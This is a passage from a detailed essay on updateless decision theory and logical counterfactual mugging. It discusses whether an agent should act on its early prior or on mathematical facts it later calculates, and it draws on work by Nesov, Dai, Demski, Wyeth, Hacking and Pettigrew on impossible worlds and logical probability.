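So UDT uses evidence if Omega takes that evidence as given when making its prediction, and otherwise ignores it. If calculations worked the same way, an agent could keep its early prior and still benefit from most of the mathematics it learned. Demski and colleagues want a theory that allows this but do not yet know how to get one, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking.

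#### An agent that chooses a different successor

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a reason to doubt that agents would choose updateless successors. In its example, Alice follows evidential decision theory (EDT). She and Bob each choose a program to play a game for them in which either program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. The options are a program that never pays and one that uses an updateless form of EDT.

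If Alice and Bob both pick the updateless program, the two copies will almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will pick it. Her updateless program would therefore pay, because it would calculate an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 from paying and nothing from refusing. But Alice believes that *her* choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do. She therefore thinks that sending a program that pays would cost her $1 and bring her nothing, so she sends the one that never pays.

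The programs' decisions are correlated with each other, but Alice's decision is not correlated with Bob's or his program's. The same thing could happen to an agent that is already updateless. Its decision today about what to become is a different event from its later self's decision, and under the agent's own prior the two may be correlated with different facts. The agent might then not want its later self to act on correlations that today's decision does not have.

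Demski replied that results of this kind always depend on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when a UDT agent would keep using UDT than whether it would. To exclude the counterexample, he would assume that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces the agent to perform it. He sees this as part of the familiar requirement that the environment should respond to an agent's policy and not to how the agent computes it.

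The critic agreed that the assumption would probably suffice, but thought it was a big one. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a thousand years later the resulting superintelligence decides whether to take it. The person's decision is presumably correlated mostly with those of other humans and evolved species, and the AI's mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski accepted that UDT may need to be generalized. He treats the theorems as sanity checks, and would consider UDT successful if it chose a reasonable successor where the assumptions fail, even one that was not a UDT agent.

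This dispute mostly doesn't affect Slepnev's argument about P. Finnveden assumes that nobody predicts or observes what anyone else chooses, and says that the updateless program would be much better if Alice and Bob could see each other's programs. In Slepnev's problem, Omega predicts P, so the AI's choice of P affects what it wins. The counterexample is a problem for the broader claim that an agent that wants to be reflectively consistent should adopt UDT. It may be especially relevant to mathematics, since the agent that writes P and the P that pays differ precisely in what they have been able to compute.

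#### Later results on self-trust

Other recent work on agents that approve successors like themselves does not settle the matter. In James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a program has to take some chocolate and accept only successors that are safe in the same way. Programs that rely on proofs have trouble with this because of Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. At first, Payor's program cannot prove that it is safe. It accepts itself once he changes the test so that it only has to prove that each later successor will come with its own proof of safety. However, the result concerns trust in proofs, and the program never has to give weight to anything it has disproved.

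*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft online by June 2026, tries to extend the theorem of Demski and colleagues to agents that are not logically omniscient. It replaces the assumption about knowing the value of a later choice with one that allows an error. The error carries over to the conclusion without growing, and the draft argues that if the agent learns in a suitable way, the error averages to zero in the long run.

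If the proofs are sound, this removes one of the less realistic assumptions. But the draft uses the agent's estimates at a single moment to compare keeping the theory with modifying it. In the mugging, the difficulty arises because the estimates change between the writing of P and the request for money. Demski has meanwhile turned to agents that do update. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, describes a project on when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another.

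### Keeping faith with a past self

One can also defend paying without claiming that it is the rational choice once the digit is known. A proposal called commitment theory holds that UDT and similar theories have always been about how an agent should bind its later selves, rather than which act is best in the agent's situation.

The proposal starts from cases where nearly everyone would want to commit in advance. If a blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay, for example, it is clearly worth committing to refuse, because he will then leave you alone. There are many situations like this and you cannot foresee them all, so you might make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that has made this commitment pays Omega out of loyalty to its past self, as someone might keep a promise that has turned out badly. It can admit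 that the digit is even, that the $10,000 was never available, and that paying will only cost it $100.

Philosophers have defended similar ideas. Edward McClennen argued in his theory of resolute choice that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when one of its steps has become unattractive, and Christopher Meacham has proposed that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do. Under commitment theory, the agent should do the same thing, but the word "rational" keeps the meaning it has in the ordinary theories.

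A case adapted from William MacAskill shows how demanding this is. You must take one of two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left one that will burn you to death, while taking the right one means a few hours of cleaning. A predictor put the bomb there only if it expected you to take the right box, and it is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Committing in advance to the left box spares you the cleaning at a minuscule risk of death, which many people would accept. Under commitment theory, you must then take the left box even though you can see the bomb. The theory's defenders think this is easier to understand as keeping a commitment than as making the best choice available.

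For the digit of pi, the proposal removes any need to believe in, or care about, a world with different arithmetic. How far the commitment extends is less clear. Whether a general commitment is worth making depends on the agent's probabilities when it makes it. Someone who makes one today therefore has reason to include deals that depend on distant digits of pi, but not deals that would pay only if 2 + 2 were 5. Dai's paperclip maximizer wakes up with a working calculator, and may have no ignorant past self whose commitment it could keep.

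The proposal's author prefers a different account and thinks this one ultimately fails. To explain why it is *correct* to honour the commitment when doing so brings only a loss, one has to address the questions about alternative realities that the proposal was designed to avoid.

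## The case for updating on mathematics

When choosing a policy, an agent can ignore its observations but still use the results of its calculations. Such an agent would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss but refuse after working out that the digit of pi is even. A reader of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* calls this the natural place to draw the line, because such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Anyone who draws the line there has to explain why calculations should count when observations do not. Nesov offered an explanation in 2012, three years after using the digit of pi to argue that the two cases were alike.

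### Learning where one is and learning what exists

When a coin lands tails, a UDT agent learns only which of its possible worlds it might be in, and the worlds where the coin landed heads count as much as before. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Nesov argues that an agent that learns a mathematical fact instead learns what those worlds are like, or which worlds there are at all. If the digit is proved to be even, there is no world where a counterpart of the agent could receive the $10,000.

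Nesov compares opening a box with reading a calculator. If the agent opens a box and finds it empty, it learns only that it is not in one of the worlds where that box is full. If it works out a sum, it learns what every working calculator in every world will show. He adds that the boundary is not sharp. Whether an observation is like opening a box or reading a calculator depends on the agent's collection of worlds and its prior over them.

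UDT had not needed this distinction because people usually assumed that the agent had more than enough computing power, so observations only told it where it was. An agent that is still learning mathematics can find, partway through a policy, that the whole policy is worth less than it thought. It could have predicted this at the start, along with how good the policy would look if the digit turned out odd. Nesov did not know how an agent should balance these points of view. His tentative answer for this puzzle was to refuse.

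A defender of paying can point out that Nesov's original coin was deterministic, so it was never going to land heads either. Another comment on Soto's post suggests a reply. Every hypothesis about how the coin will land is logically consistent, so even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to look to learn the result. But the agent knows in advance that only one hypothesis about the digit is consistent, and it needs only more computing power to find out which.

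One of Slepnev's readers tried to blur the distinction by imagining an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination the agent can work out once it solves a certain mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the solution. Nesov mostly agreed that these two kinds of ignorance are similar, but he said the puzzle is about whether learning the solution is like finding out which world one is in, and he thought it was not.

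Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Soto doubts that anyone can separate calculation from observation cleanly, though he grants that this may not matter in practice. The reader who proposed the line saw no difficulty for an agent with a defined channel for its observations. Whatever comes through the channel is an observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is a calculation. This line differs from Nesov's, since an agent would pay if it heard from Omega that the digit is even but refuse if it calculated this itself. Nesov's argument applies to both cases, because an agent can also learn what is true in every world from a trustworthy report of the digit.

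### Facts that both parties know

Nesov reached the same answer by treating UDT as a form of coordination. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails cannot communicate. Each can still set aside its own observation, work out the best joint plan from what they both know, and then use the observation to find its part in the plan. The agents only need to share this knowledge when they decide, so the plan can use facts that neither knew at the earlier time when they could have made a commitment.

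Nesov at first said that the paperclip maximizer should keep control in Dai's bargain, because both maximizers can find out that the digit is odd. A joint plan between agents who know this gives no weight to what would happen if the digit were even.

But the staples maximizer whose cooperation matters is the one that would have had control if the digit were even, not the one making the request. Its calculator would have shown an even digit. Nesov came to a similar view and suggested counting four agents: the two who exist, and the two who would have existed if the digit had been even. The digit is not the same for all four, so a plan they could all follow could not depend on it, and swapping control would be best again. The argument for refusing works only if the two impossible agents are not counted, and Nesov did not settle whether they should be.

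Slepnev also challenged Nesov on the mugging. About half of all digits are even, so an agent that met a thousand Omegas, each with a different digit, could expect to make 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4,950,000 by always paying and nothing by always refusing. Nesov replied that this agent would be cooperating with players of other games, which is a different problem. In any single game where an agent is asked to pay, it does best by refusing. They agreed that anyone posing the thought experiment should specify whether there are other games.

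An agent that updates on mathematics can still pay in some games that involve a digit. Another of Slepnev's readers imagines that Omega first tosses a coin to decide which parity will cost the agent money. The digit is 8 however the coin lands, so the agent can compare two consistent worlds without assuming any false arithmetic. The reader would pay in this game even if the mathematical fact were as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

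### Calculating the digit and winning either way

Dai told Nesov on the forum in 2009 that an agent could win in either case by calculating the digit. He imagines an agent that expects Omega's visit but cannot yet calculate the digit, and asks how it would want its later self to act. One plan is for the later self to calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the later self to see whether it would pay. The simulated self calculates an odd digit and hands over $100, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, the later self keeps its money. Before the calculation, this plan has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

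This assumes that Omega runs the agent's calculation unaltered and treats the resulting payment as proof that the agent would have paid on an even digit. The Omega in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) instead alters the result before testing the agent. Against that Omega, Dai's plan is worth nothing, while always paying is worth $4,950.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* develops a version in which the agent knows the digit before it chooses a policy. The digit is binary, and the policy is a decision about whether to pay on seeing a 0. If the digit is really 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent whose policy is to pay. If the digit is 0, Omega takes $1 from it. For an agent that thinks the digit is 1 with probability p, the policy of paying is worth

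2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is positive when p is above 1/3. An agent that knows nothing about the digit sets p at 1/2, adopts the policy, and expects to make $0.50. An agent that has worked out the digit has a p close to 1 or close to 0. If the digit is 1, it adopts the policy of paying on a 0, confident that it will never see one, and collects $2. If the digit is 0, it refuses and loses nothing. Averaged over the two possible digits, it makes $1.

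Here too the result depends on Omega's test. The agent is willing to adopt the policy because it knows the digit is 1. If Omega asks which policy the agent would have adopted after calculating a 0, the agent gets nothing, because it would have adopted a policy of refusing.

Making the agent calculate the wrong digit might be very hard, though. The agent in this version uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market among many small programs. Some of these programs calculate the digit by well-known methods, some estimate it by random sampling, and others calculate it in encrypted form. Omega could change the calculations it recognizes, but the others would still give the true digit, and changing them all would require changing most of mathematics.

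Demski imagines the false case differently. In the discussion of his *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), he says that if the digit were even, he would expect the agent to discover this eventually, though he is not sure the agent should be able to discover the parity at all. If he is right, every method gives the same false answer in the hypothetical case, so the agent cannot tell that the case is hypothetical. Dai's plan then fails however many methods the agent uses.

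Even if Omega can change the digit, the agent can still gain by looking at a related bit that Omega leaves unchanged. Suppose the mugging depends on the second of two bits, with the same stakes of $2 and $1. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. One that looks at the first bit and pays only if it is 1 expects 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. If Omega also changes the first bit in its hypothetical case, looking doesn't help, and the agent should choose its policy before looking.

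*Doubts about Updatelessness* generalizes this by proving that information that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical case can never lower the value of the best policy, so the agent should learn as much of it as possible before choosing. The proof uses ordinary probability theory and does not strictly cover uncertainty about mathematics. If the result carries over, an agent could use nearly all the mathematics it knows, but not the digit, because that is the fact Omega changes in the hypothetical case.

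### An early mistake that the agent cannot undo

Cole Wyeth objects in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that the agent's prior might be bad even if Omega is fair and precise. He thinks a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. Updateful agents can usually recover from a bad prior, because reasonable priors tend to converge as evidence comes in, but updateless agents keep judging policies by the beliefs they started with. If those include beliefs about mathematics, an agent might follow a bad strategy forever because its prior was wrong about a theorem.

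Suppose an agent starts 90% confident that a conjecture is false. Omega asks for $100 if the conjecture is true, and would have given the agent $20 if it were false. By the agent's prior, paying is worth 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100 = $8. The agent later proves the conjecture, but it still pays $100 every time Omega asks. If it had started at 50%, paying would have been worth −$40, and it would never have paid.

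How much harm this does depends on how early the prior dates from. Wyeth spent a week talking to people who work on UDT and found that they disagreed about how early it should be. The most extreme view is that the prior should date from before the agent existed, since others may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. An agent that reasons from that point knows only what it can work out about the universe by thought alone. Wyeth doubts that many priors would be safe to use that way.

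One could defend starting from total ignorance by supposing that every mathematically possible universe exists and that the agent should do well across all of them. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe the other universes exist, and he expects agents that care only about ours to outcompete agents that care about all of them.

The prior could instead date from soon after the agent's creation, when it knows some basic facts. But then it is unclear why the agent shouldn't just make its commitments at that time. Wyeth answers that no agent can think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work some of them out later and act as if it had made them earlier. This makes UDT partly a theory about limited computing power, and it becomes natural for the agent to go back to its old beliefs about mathematics as well as its old beliefs about the world. Wyeth sees the elegance of this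 but "just would not build a robot that way."

Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's post, denies that updateless agents refuse to learn. He says they respond to new information in the way their past selves would have wanted, so they never need to stay ignorant of anything. This is a good answer for the straight bet on a digit, where calculating first is the best policy under the agent's prior. It is a weaker answer for the agent with the conjecture, which has learned the truth and still pays because paying is the best policy under its prior. Soto accepts Yudkowsky's description but thinks a bad prior can still trap an agent, since the prior determines which information the agent's actions may depend on. Demski, who defends UDT, also discusses this worry in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

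Wyeth would rather have the agent use evidential decision theory (EDT) and everything it currently knows to decide which policies to bind itself to. LessWrong users call the result "Son of EDT", because it is what an EDT agent would turn itself into. It does well in games with predictors if it expected to face them, which Wyeth thinks is the reasonable standard. He expects it to act about as sensibly as UDT, except perhaps in situations that arise around the time of its creation.

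He admits that his alternative has many of UDT's problems if the agent can modify itself. The agent might begin modifying itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing, and make its early mistakes permanent. He thinks mathematics might cause somewhat less trouble than it does for UDT. The agent can use whatever mathematics it knows each time it modifies itself, and it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself.

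EDT also does not tile, in Demski and colleagues' sense, so an EDT agent can have a motive to stop using EDT. It might modify itself in increasingly strange ways until nobody can understand its policy, though Wyeth suspects it would not be that bad. He leaves open that UDT could solve the problem with a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them.

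### Binding oneself in advance

The reader who would update only on calculations concedes that this agent does badly in a world full of logical counterfactual muggings, but sees no reason to expect many such offers. If the offers were common, the agent could commit itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent that pays. Slepnev's argument about writing a successor shows why an updateful agent would want to do this before it learns the digit.

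Committing to pay can be worthwhile even if the agent is unsure that Omega will come. Suppose the agent cannot yet calculate the digit and thinks there is a probability q that Omega will make the usual offer later. The commitment is worth q × $4,950, so the agent should make it if that is more than it costs. If it costs $1, the agent should commit when the offer has a one in a thousand chance of arriving, which makes the commitment worth $4.95, but not when the chance is one in ten thousand, which makes it worth about $0.50.

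The comparison below assumes that commitments cost nothing and that Omega takes them into account. The updateless agent uses the prior it had before it knew the digit, and the values are what an agent would calculate at that time.

| Situation | Updateless agent | Updateful agent that can bind itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bet on the digit, with time to calculate | Calculates first: $5,000 | Calculates first: $5,000 | $0 |
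| Omega's offer, foreseen while the digit is unknown | Pays: $4,950 | Binds itself, then pays: $4,950 | $0 |
| Omega's offer, not foreseen until the digit is known | Pays: $4,950 | Refuses: $0 | $4,950 |

The two agents act differently only when the updateful agent did not foresee the offer while it was ignorant. The updateful agent then ends up $100 better off than the updateless one if the digit is even, and $10,000 worse off if it is odd. An updateless agent whose prior already included the fact that the digit is even would also refuse.

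Defenders of UDT think unforeseen offers matter more than this suggests. Nesov names two severe problems with relying on commitments. An agent is not always around early enough to make them, and it has to plan for every detail of what might happen. Soto agrees that muggings like Omega's will be rare, but he expects equivalent situations when AI systems with different priors bargain. He adds that an agent would have to choose its commitments before thinking much about anything, so it might choose badly. The reader accepted that their agent would lose some value and said commitments were only a patch. They also thought Soto's bargaining examples were better evidence against ignoring mathematics, because the updateless agents in them seemed to make terrible decisions.

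One might still object to a theory that an agent has to supplement with commitments. Philosophers call planning that takes into account what one will want to do later "sophisticated choice". A sophisticated agent refuses to pay Omega, but it is not dynamically inconsistent, because it never makes a plan that it later abandons. Dai points out that before the coin lands, this agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could, so it does not endorse its own way of choosing. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, an agent may use it. The commenter who raised sophisticated choice agrees that it may fail this test, but he thinks that treating a need for commitments as a flaw begs the question.

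Dai's paperclip maximizer is the hardest case for the claim that updateful agents lose little. It has already checked the digit when it hears the proposal, so it never has a chance to commit to the swap before knowing the parity. But it would count the missed swap as a loss only if it still gave a probability of one half to a parity it has already ruled out with its calculator.

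## Whether a contradiction can have positive probability

Savage's bettor must bet money on a remote digit of pi without having calculated it. Dai's paperclip maximizer has calculated its digit, but an updateless agent in its place would still give the wrong parity a weight of one half. Most philosophical work on uncertainty about mathematics concerns people who, like the bettor, haven't done the calculation, and arguments that defend them may not apply to an agent that has.

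Some impossible statements are easier to recognize than others. "The 10,000th digit of pi is odd and it is not odd" is an explicit contradiction, so anyone can reject it from its form alone. "The 10,000th digit of pi is odd" is just as impossible, but refuting it takes a long calculation. Once an agent has done that calculation, the statement is a known-false proposition for that agent, meaning a mathematical statement that the agent has itself refuted. Standard probability theory assigns both statements a probability of zero. Savage's bettor needs an exception to this rule for a digit they have not calculated, while an updateless agent that pays in logical counterfactual mugging needs an exception for a digit it has already calculated.

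### Why the usual rules give zero

Suppose A entails B. Then B can be true along with A or without it, and these cases exclude each other, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B & not-A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). An explicit contradiction has probability zero, because its negation is a logical truth and has probability one. Anything that entails a contradiction therefore has probability zero too.

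"The digit is odd" contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must give it probability zero. The rules of probability make no allowance for how hard the calculation is, so this holds whether the refutation takes two steps or two million.

With a prior that obeys these rules, an updateless agent has no reason to pay in the mugging. Even before the calculation, the prior assigns zero probability to the digit being odd, so the policy of paying has an expected value of −$100.

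### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by looking at the bets a person's probabilities would lead them to accept. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should be willing to pay anything under $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that is bound to lose money overall a Dutch book. If a person's probabilities would lead them to accept one, this counts as a sign that the probabilities are irrational.

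By this test, no refutable statement should have a positive probability. Someone who gives "the 10,000th digit is odd" a probability of one half will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is true. The digit is 8 in every possible world, so they are certain to lose what they paid. In general, anyone who pays p for a $1 bet on a refutable statement is certain to lose p.

A similar argument by James Joyce uses accuracy instead of money. If we measure inaccuracy by the square of the error, a probability of one half for a contradiction scores 0.25, while a probability of zero scores 0. Zero is therefore more accurate in every possible world.

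The natural reply is that the loss is certain only to someone who has done the calculation. Consider a person who is 60% confident that the digit is odd and also 60% confident that it is not. They will pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that return $1 between them, so a bookmaker can take 20 cents from them without knowing the digit of pi. If they are 50% confident of each, they pay $1 for the pair and get $1 back. The bookmaker can then be sure of a profit only if he knows which bet will lose and sells them that one alone. He could profit in the same way from people betting on a race he has already watched, and nobody would call them irrational.

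### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) addresses Savage's problem with the digit of pi by developing this reply into a theory. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) sets out the theory in detail and extends it to cover learning a piece of mathematics.

Under both the betting argument and the accuracy argument, a choice is irrational if another option does better in every world in a given set. The result therefore depends on which worlds are in the set. If it held only the actual world, every losing bet would be irrational. Even the set of all metaphysically possible worlds, meaning every way that things could really have been, is too small. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so there is no possible world in which Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker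 and Ture was not. But someone who does not know that they were the same man can reasonably bet as though such a world were possible.

Hacking's set contains the *personally possible* worlds, those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. Some may be impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might be that break the laws of logic or mathematics. For example, someone who has not thought long enough about prime numbers may not have ruled out a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes.

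A person's probabilities must then be a weighted average over the worlds that are personally possible for them. Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". At first, the person hasn't noticed this.

| What the person has worked out | Combinations of true and false still open | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Each lies between 0 and 1 |
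| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

At first, the person may even think A is more likely than C, although A entails C. As they work out how the sentences are related, their probabilities begin to follow the ordinary rules.

The same theory applies to Savage's bettor. Until the bettor calculates the digit, worlds where it is odd and worlds where it is even are both personally possible, and a probability of one half for each is coherent. A 50-cent bet on "odd" therefore no longer loses in every relevant world.

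#### What learning does to the probabilities

Once the person has shown that a statement is false, it is false in every world they have left, so its probability must be zero. The remaining worlds keep their relative weights. In Pettigrew's example, suppose the person knows what C means and gives these weights to the four open combinations: 2/12 to both A and B being true, 1/12 to A alone, 6/12 to B alone and 3/12 to neither. The probability of A is then 1/4, that of B is 2/3 and that of C is 3/4. If a truth table then shows that A and B cannot both be true, the person scales up the weights of the other three combinations to total one. The probability of A falls to 1/10, that of B to 3/5 and that of C to 7/10.

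Someone who plans to respond in any other way is open to a Dutch strategy. This is a set of bets, some offered before the person learns the result and some after, that together lose money whatever the result is. David Lewis first gave the argument for ordinary evidence, and Pettigrew applies it to mathematics. He sees no difference in kind between a proof and an observation in this respect, since both remove worlds from the list.

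Sinan Dogramaci worries that a rule of this kind is empty, because any statement might be one that somebody has not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that the rule still binds each person to what they have ruled out for themselves. He has proved many times that (p → q) entails (¬q → ¬p), so the rule requires him to be certain of it. He could still break the rule if some fault between his reasoning and his belief left him only 50% confident after the proof. An updateless agent that has refuted a statement and still acts on a weight of one half for it might seem to an observer to have this fault.

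#### Why an ideal agent would know all of logic

Pettigrew uses a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good to answer another objection, that the theory excuses people who never bother to think. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a person's later decision, as judged by their current probabilities, and raises it if the information could change what they decide. If the information has a cost, they should still get it whenever the expected gain is larger. So someone offered the straight bet on the 10,000th digit is irrational if they don't calculate the digit first, unless calculating it costs more than the $50 it is expected to save.

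The standard therefore differs from person to person. Pettigrew has worked through de Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not", about a hundred times, and would be irrational to doubt them. A student who has just met truth tables might not be irrational to doubt them, because deriving them would take the student much more effort. An agent with unlimited speed and memory can reason without effort, so it ought to know every logical truth, though it may still not know facts that it would have to observe.

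This conclusion fits poorly with the idealised agents that decision theorists often imagine. An agent with unlimited computing power is never in the position of Savage's bettor, and it never faces the logical version of the mugging.

Some philosophers think the full requirement needs no such softening. De Canson (2020), in the first paper of her thesis *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, defends the view that agents ought to be logically omniscient and that rationality requires nothing more. She argues that critics who find this too demanding assume that a belief is justified by the consequences of holding it. She instead judges a belief by whether the agent's means of inquiry warrant it, and argues that the objection then fails. A defender of logical priors could not easily adopt her standard. Slepnev's reason for keeping the old probabilities is that an agent with them does better, and de Canson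 does not count such benefits as justifying a belief.

### Probabilities for proofs and calculations

Daniel Garber used a version of Hacking's idea in 1983 to explain how a scientist can gain confidence in a theory by finding out what it entails. When Einstein arrived at his gravitational field equations, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory does not predict. Einstein was already certain of this shift, so it could not make him more confident in the equations. On Garber's account, he became more confident by learning that the equations entail the shift.

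Garber therefore gives the statement "the theory entails the evidence" a probability of its own. Suppose a scientist who is certain of the evidence has these probabilities:

| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| It entails the evidence | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| It does not | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The theory starts with probability 0.5. When the scientist proves the entailment and updates by ordinary conditionalization, the theory's probability rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and the bottom row's falls to 0. A logically omniscient scientist could never learn anything this way.

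In 2004, Haim Gaifman instead proposed limiting the statements that a person reasons with at any one time. The rules of probability apply in full to those statements and to no others. If they include "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" but none of the steps of the calculation, the person can give each a probability of one half without breaking any rule. Once the person adds the steps, the rules require one of those probabilities to be zero.

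In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, slides from a conference on imprecise probability, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate Savage's challenge as the question of how someone can learn from mere thinking or computing. They list two existing answers. One relaxes the requirement that anyone with probabilities for some statements must also have them for every logical combination of those statements. The other, from Good, gives up the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. Good's answer is closer to what an updateless agent does when it sets its own calculation aside.

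They propose measuring how incoherent a person is. A simple measure divides the guaranteed loss by the amount staked. The person who is 60% confident of each parity loses 20 cents on $1.20, or about 17%, while someone who is 51% confident of each loses 2 cents on $1.02, or about 2%. This keeps the usual standard of coherence but lets people fall short of it by different amounts, so calculating can count as an improvement. By any such measure, someone who still gave a statement a probability of one half after refuting it would be failing to become more coherent when they could.

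Others have looked for probabilities that a person or a machine could use. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) combines probability with the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved mathematical statements. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has suggested that mathematicians might one day accept "semi-rigorous proofs", which make a theorem very probable without establishing it. MacFie comments that such proofs would always have a subjective element. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to every statement of arithmetic.

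### What else is true if the digit is odd

To compare policies, an updateless agent needs to know both the probability it gives a false statement and how much each policy is worth in a world where that statement is true.

Suppose that a world where the 10,000th digit is odd also contains the axioms of arithmetic and everything that follows from them in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics. The axioms entail that the digit is 8, so in this world it is both odd and not odd. Any other statement then follows, a result logicians call explosion. For example, since the digit is odd, either the digit is odd or Omega pays a trillion dollars. Since the digit is not odd, Omega must pay a trillion dollars. The same reasoning shows that Omega pays nothing.

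Every statement about the agent's winnings is true in the exploded world, so the utility U(w, π) has no single value. The expected utilities of paying and refusing are therefore both undefined.

The probabilities are also wrong. If an agent gives half its weight to the actual world and half to the exploded one, "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" gets a probability of one half, because it is true only in the exploded world. But "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" gets a probability of one, because it is true in both, and "1 = 2" gets one half. There is also only one exploded world, because every contradiction implies every statement. An agent therefore could not give weight to a world where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd without giving it to a world where 0 is odd, since they are the same world.

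#### Worlds that do not contain all their consequences

The usual way to avoid explosion is to allow worlds where a statement is true but some of its consequences are not. In the 1970s, the logician Jaakko Hintikka used such worlds to describe people who don't know everything that follows from what they know. Veikko Rantala built them by treating the objects a statement is about as balls drawn from an urn. In an ordinary model, the contents of the urn stay the same because each ball is returned after it is drawn. In Rantala's models, the contents can change between draws. A statement that is false in every ordinary model can be true in one of these, and an observer who makes only a few draws may notice nothing odd.

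Pettigrew requires only that an impossible world assign true or false to each statement the person has a view about. He takes no position on what such worlds are, and notes that philosophers have extended most accounts of possible worlds to cover them. For example, Takashi Yagisawa treats impossible worlds as concrete places, while Mark Jago constructs them from positive and negative facts.

That is enough to give an uncalculated digit a coherent probability, but an updateless agent also needs to specify what else is true in each possible world. In a world where the digit is odd but the consequences of that need not follow, Omega may or may not keep its promise, and a calculation of the digit may still come out even. Someone has to stipulate these details, and the choice affects what the agent does.

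In Slepnev's straight bet, the agent wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each. Let r be the share, by weight, of odd-digit worlds where the calculation gives an odd answer, and suppose the calculation is always right if the digit is even. Betting only after an odd answer is then worth 0.5 × r × $10,000 = $5,000r, while betting without calculating is worth $4,950, so calculating first is better only if r is above 0.99. At r = 0.98, the agent would still bet after calculating that the digit is even, because it would give "odd" a probability of about 2% and expect to gain about $98, even though its calculation shows that the bet loses.

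#### Weaker logics

Another way to stop the explosion is to change the logic. Paraconsistent logics drop one of the steps that led from the contradiction to the trillion dollars, usually the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". A world can then contain a contradiction about one digit and remain consistent elsewhere.

The agent wanted a world where the digit is odd instead of even, but this gives it one where the digit is both. Omega offers $10,000 if the digit is odd and asks for $100 if it is even, so in this world Omega should apparently do both, and it is not clear what the policy of paying is worth.

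It also misdescribes what the agent is unsure about. Robbie Williams has applied Hacking's idea to people who do not know which logic is correct, but an agent that has not calculated a digit of pi may have no doubts about classical logic and still not know what follows from it.

#### Contradictions too deep to find

An agent could keep classical logic and allow any world in which no short proof reaches a contradiction. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and the shortest refutation of "the digit is odd" takes 5,000. The agent then allows the world where the digit is odd, and anyone who reasons about that world for fewer than 1,000 steps will get sensible answers about what Omega does.

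Some simple step of reasoning must still fail in this world. If every step were valid, a chain of 5,000 steps would be valid too, and the contradiction would return. The limit only ensures that nobody who stays within it will reach the contradiction.

An agent that could go past the limit might exploit this. One suggestion on LessWrong is that an agent told that the digit is even should search for a contradiction between that claim and the rest of mathematics. If the agent finds one, it must be inside Omega's test, so it pays. Otherwise, it refuses. If the search worked, the agent would win whichever parity the digit had. So a world of this kind is useful for stating the mugging only if the agent can't search far enough to find its contradictions.

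The limit is also hard to place. Pettigrew counts it as an advantage of his account that he doesn't have to separate subtle contradictions from blatant ones, since he asks only how much effort a given person would need to find the refutation. The choice of limit matters more for an updateless agent, because it has the refutation once it finishes the 5,000-step calculation. A limit based on what it can now prove would exclude the odd-digit world, so the agent has to keep the limit from before the calculation if it is to go on giving that world weight.

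### The weight after the refutation

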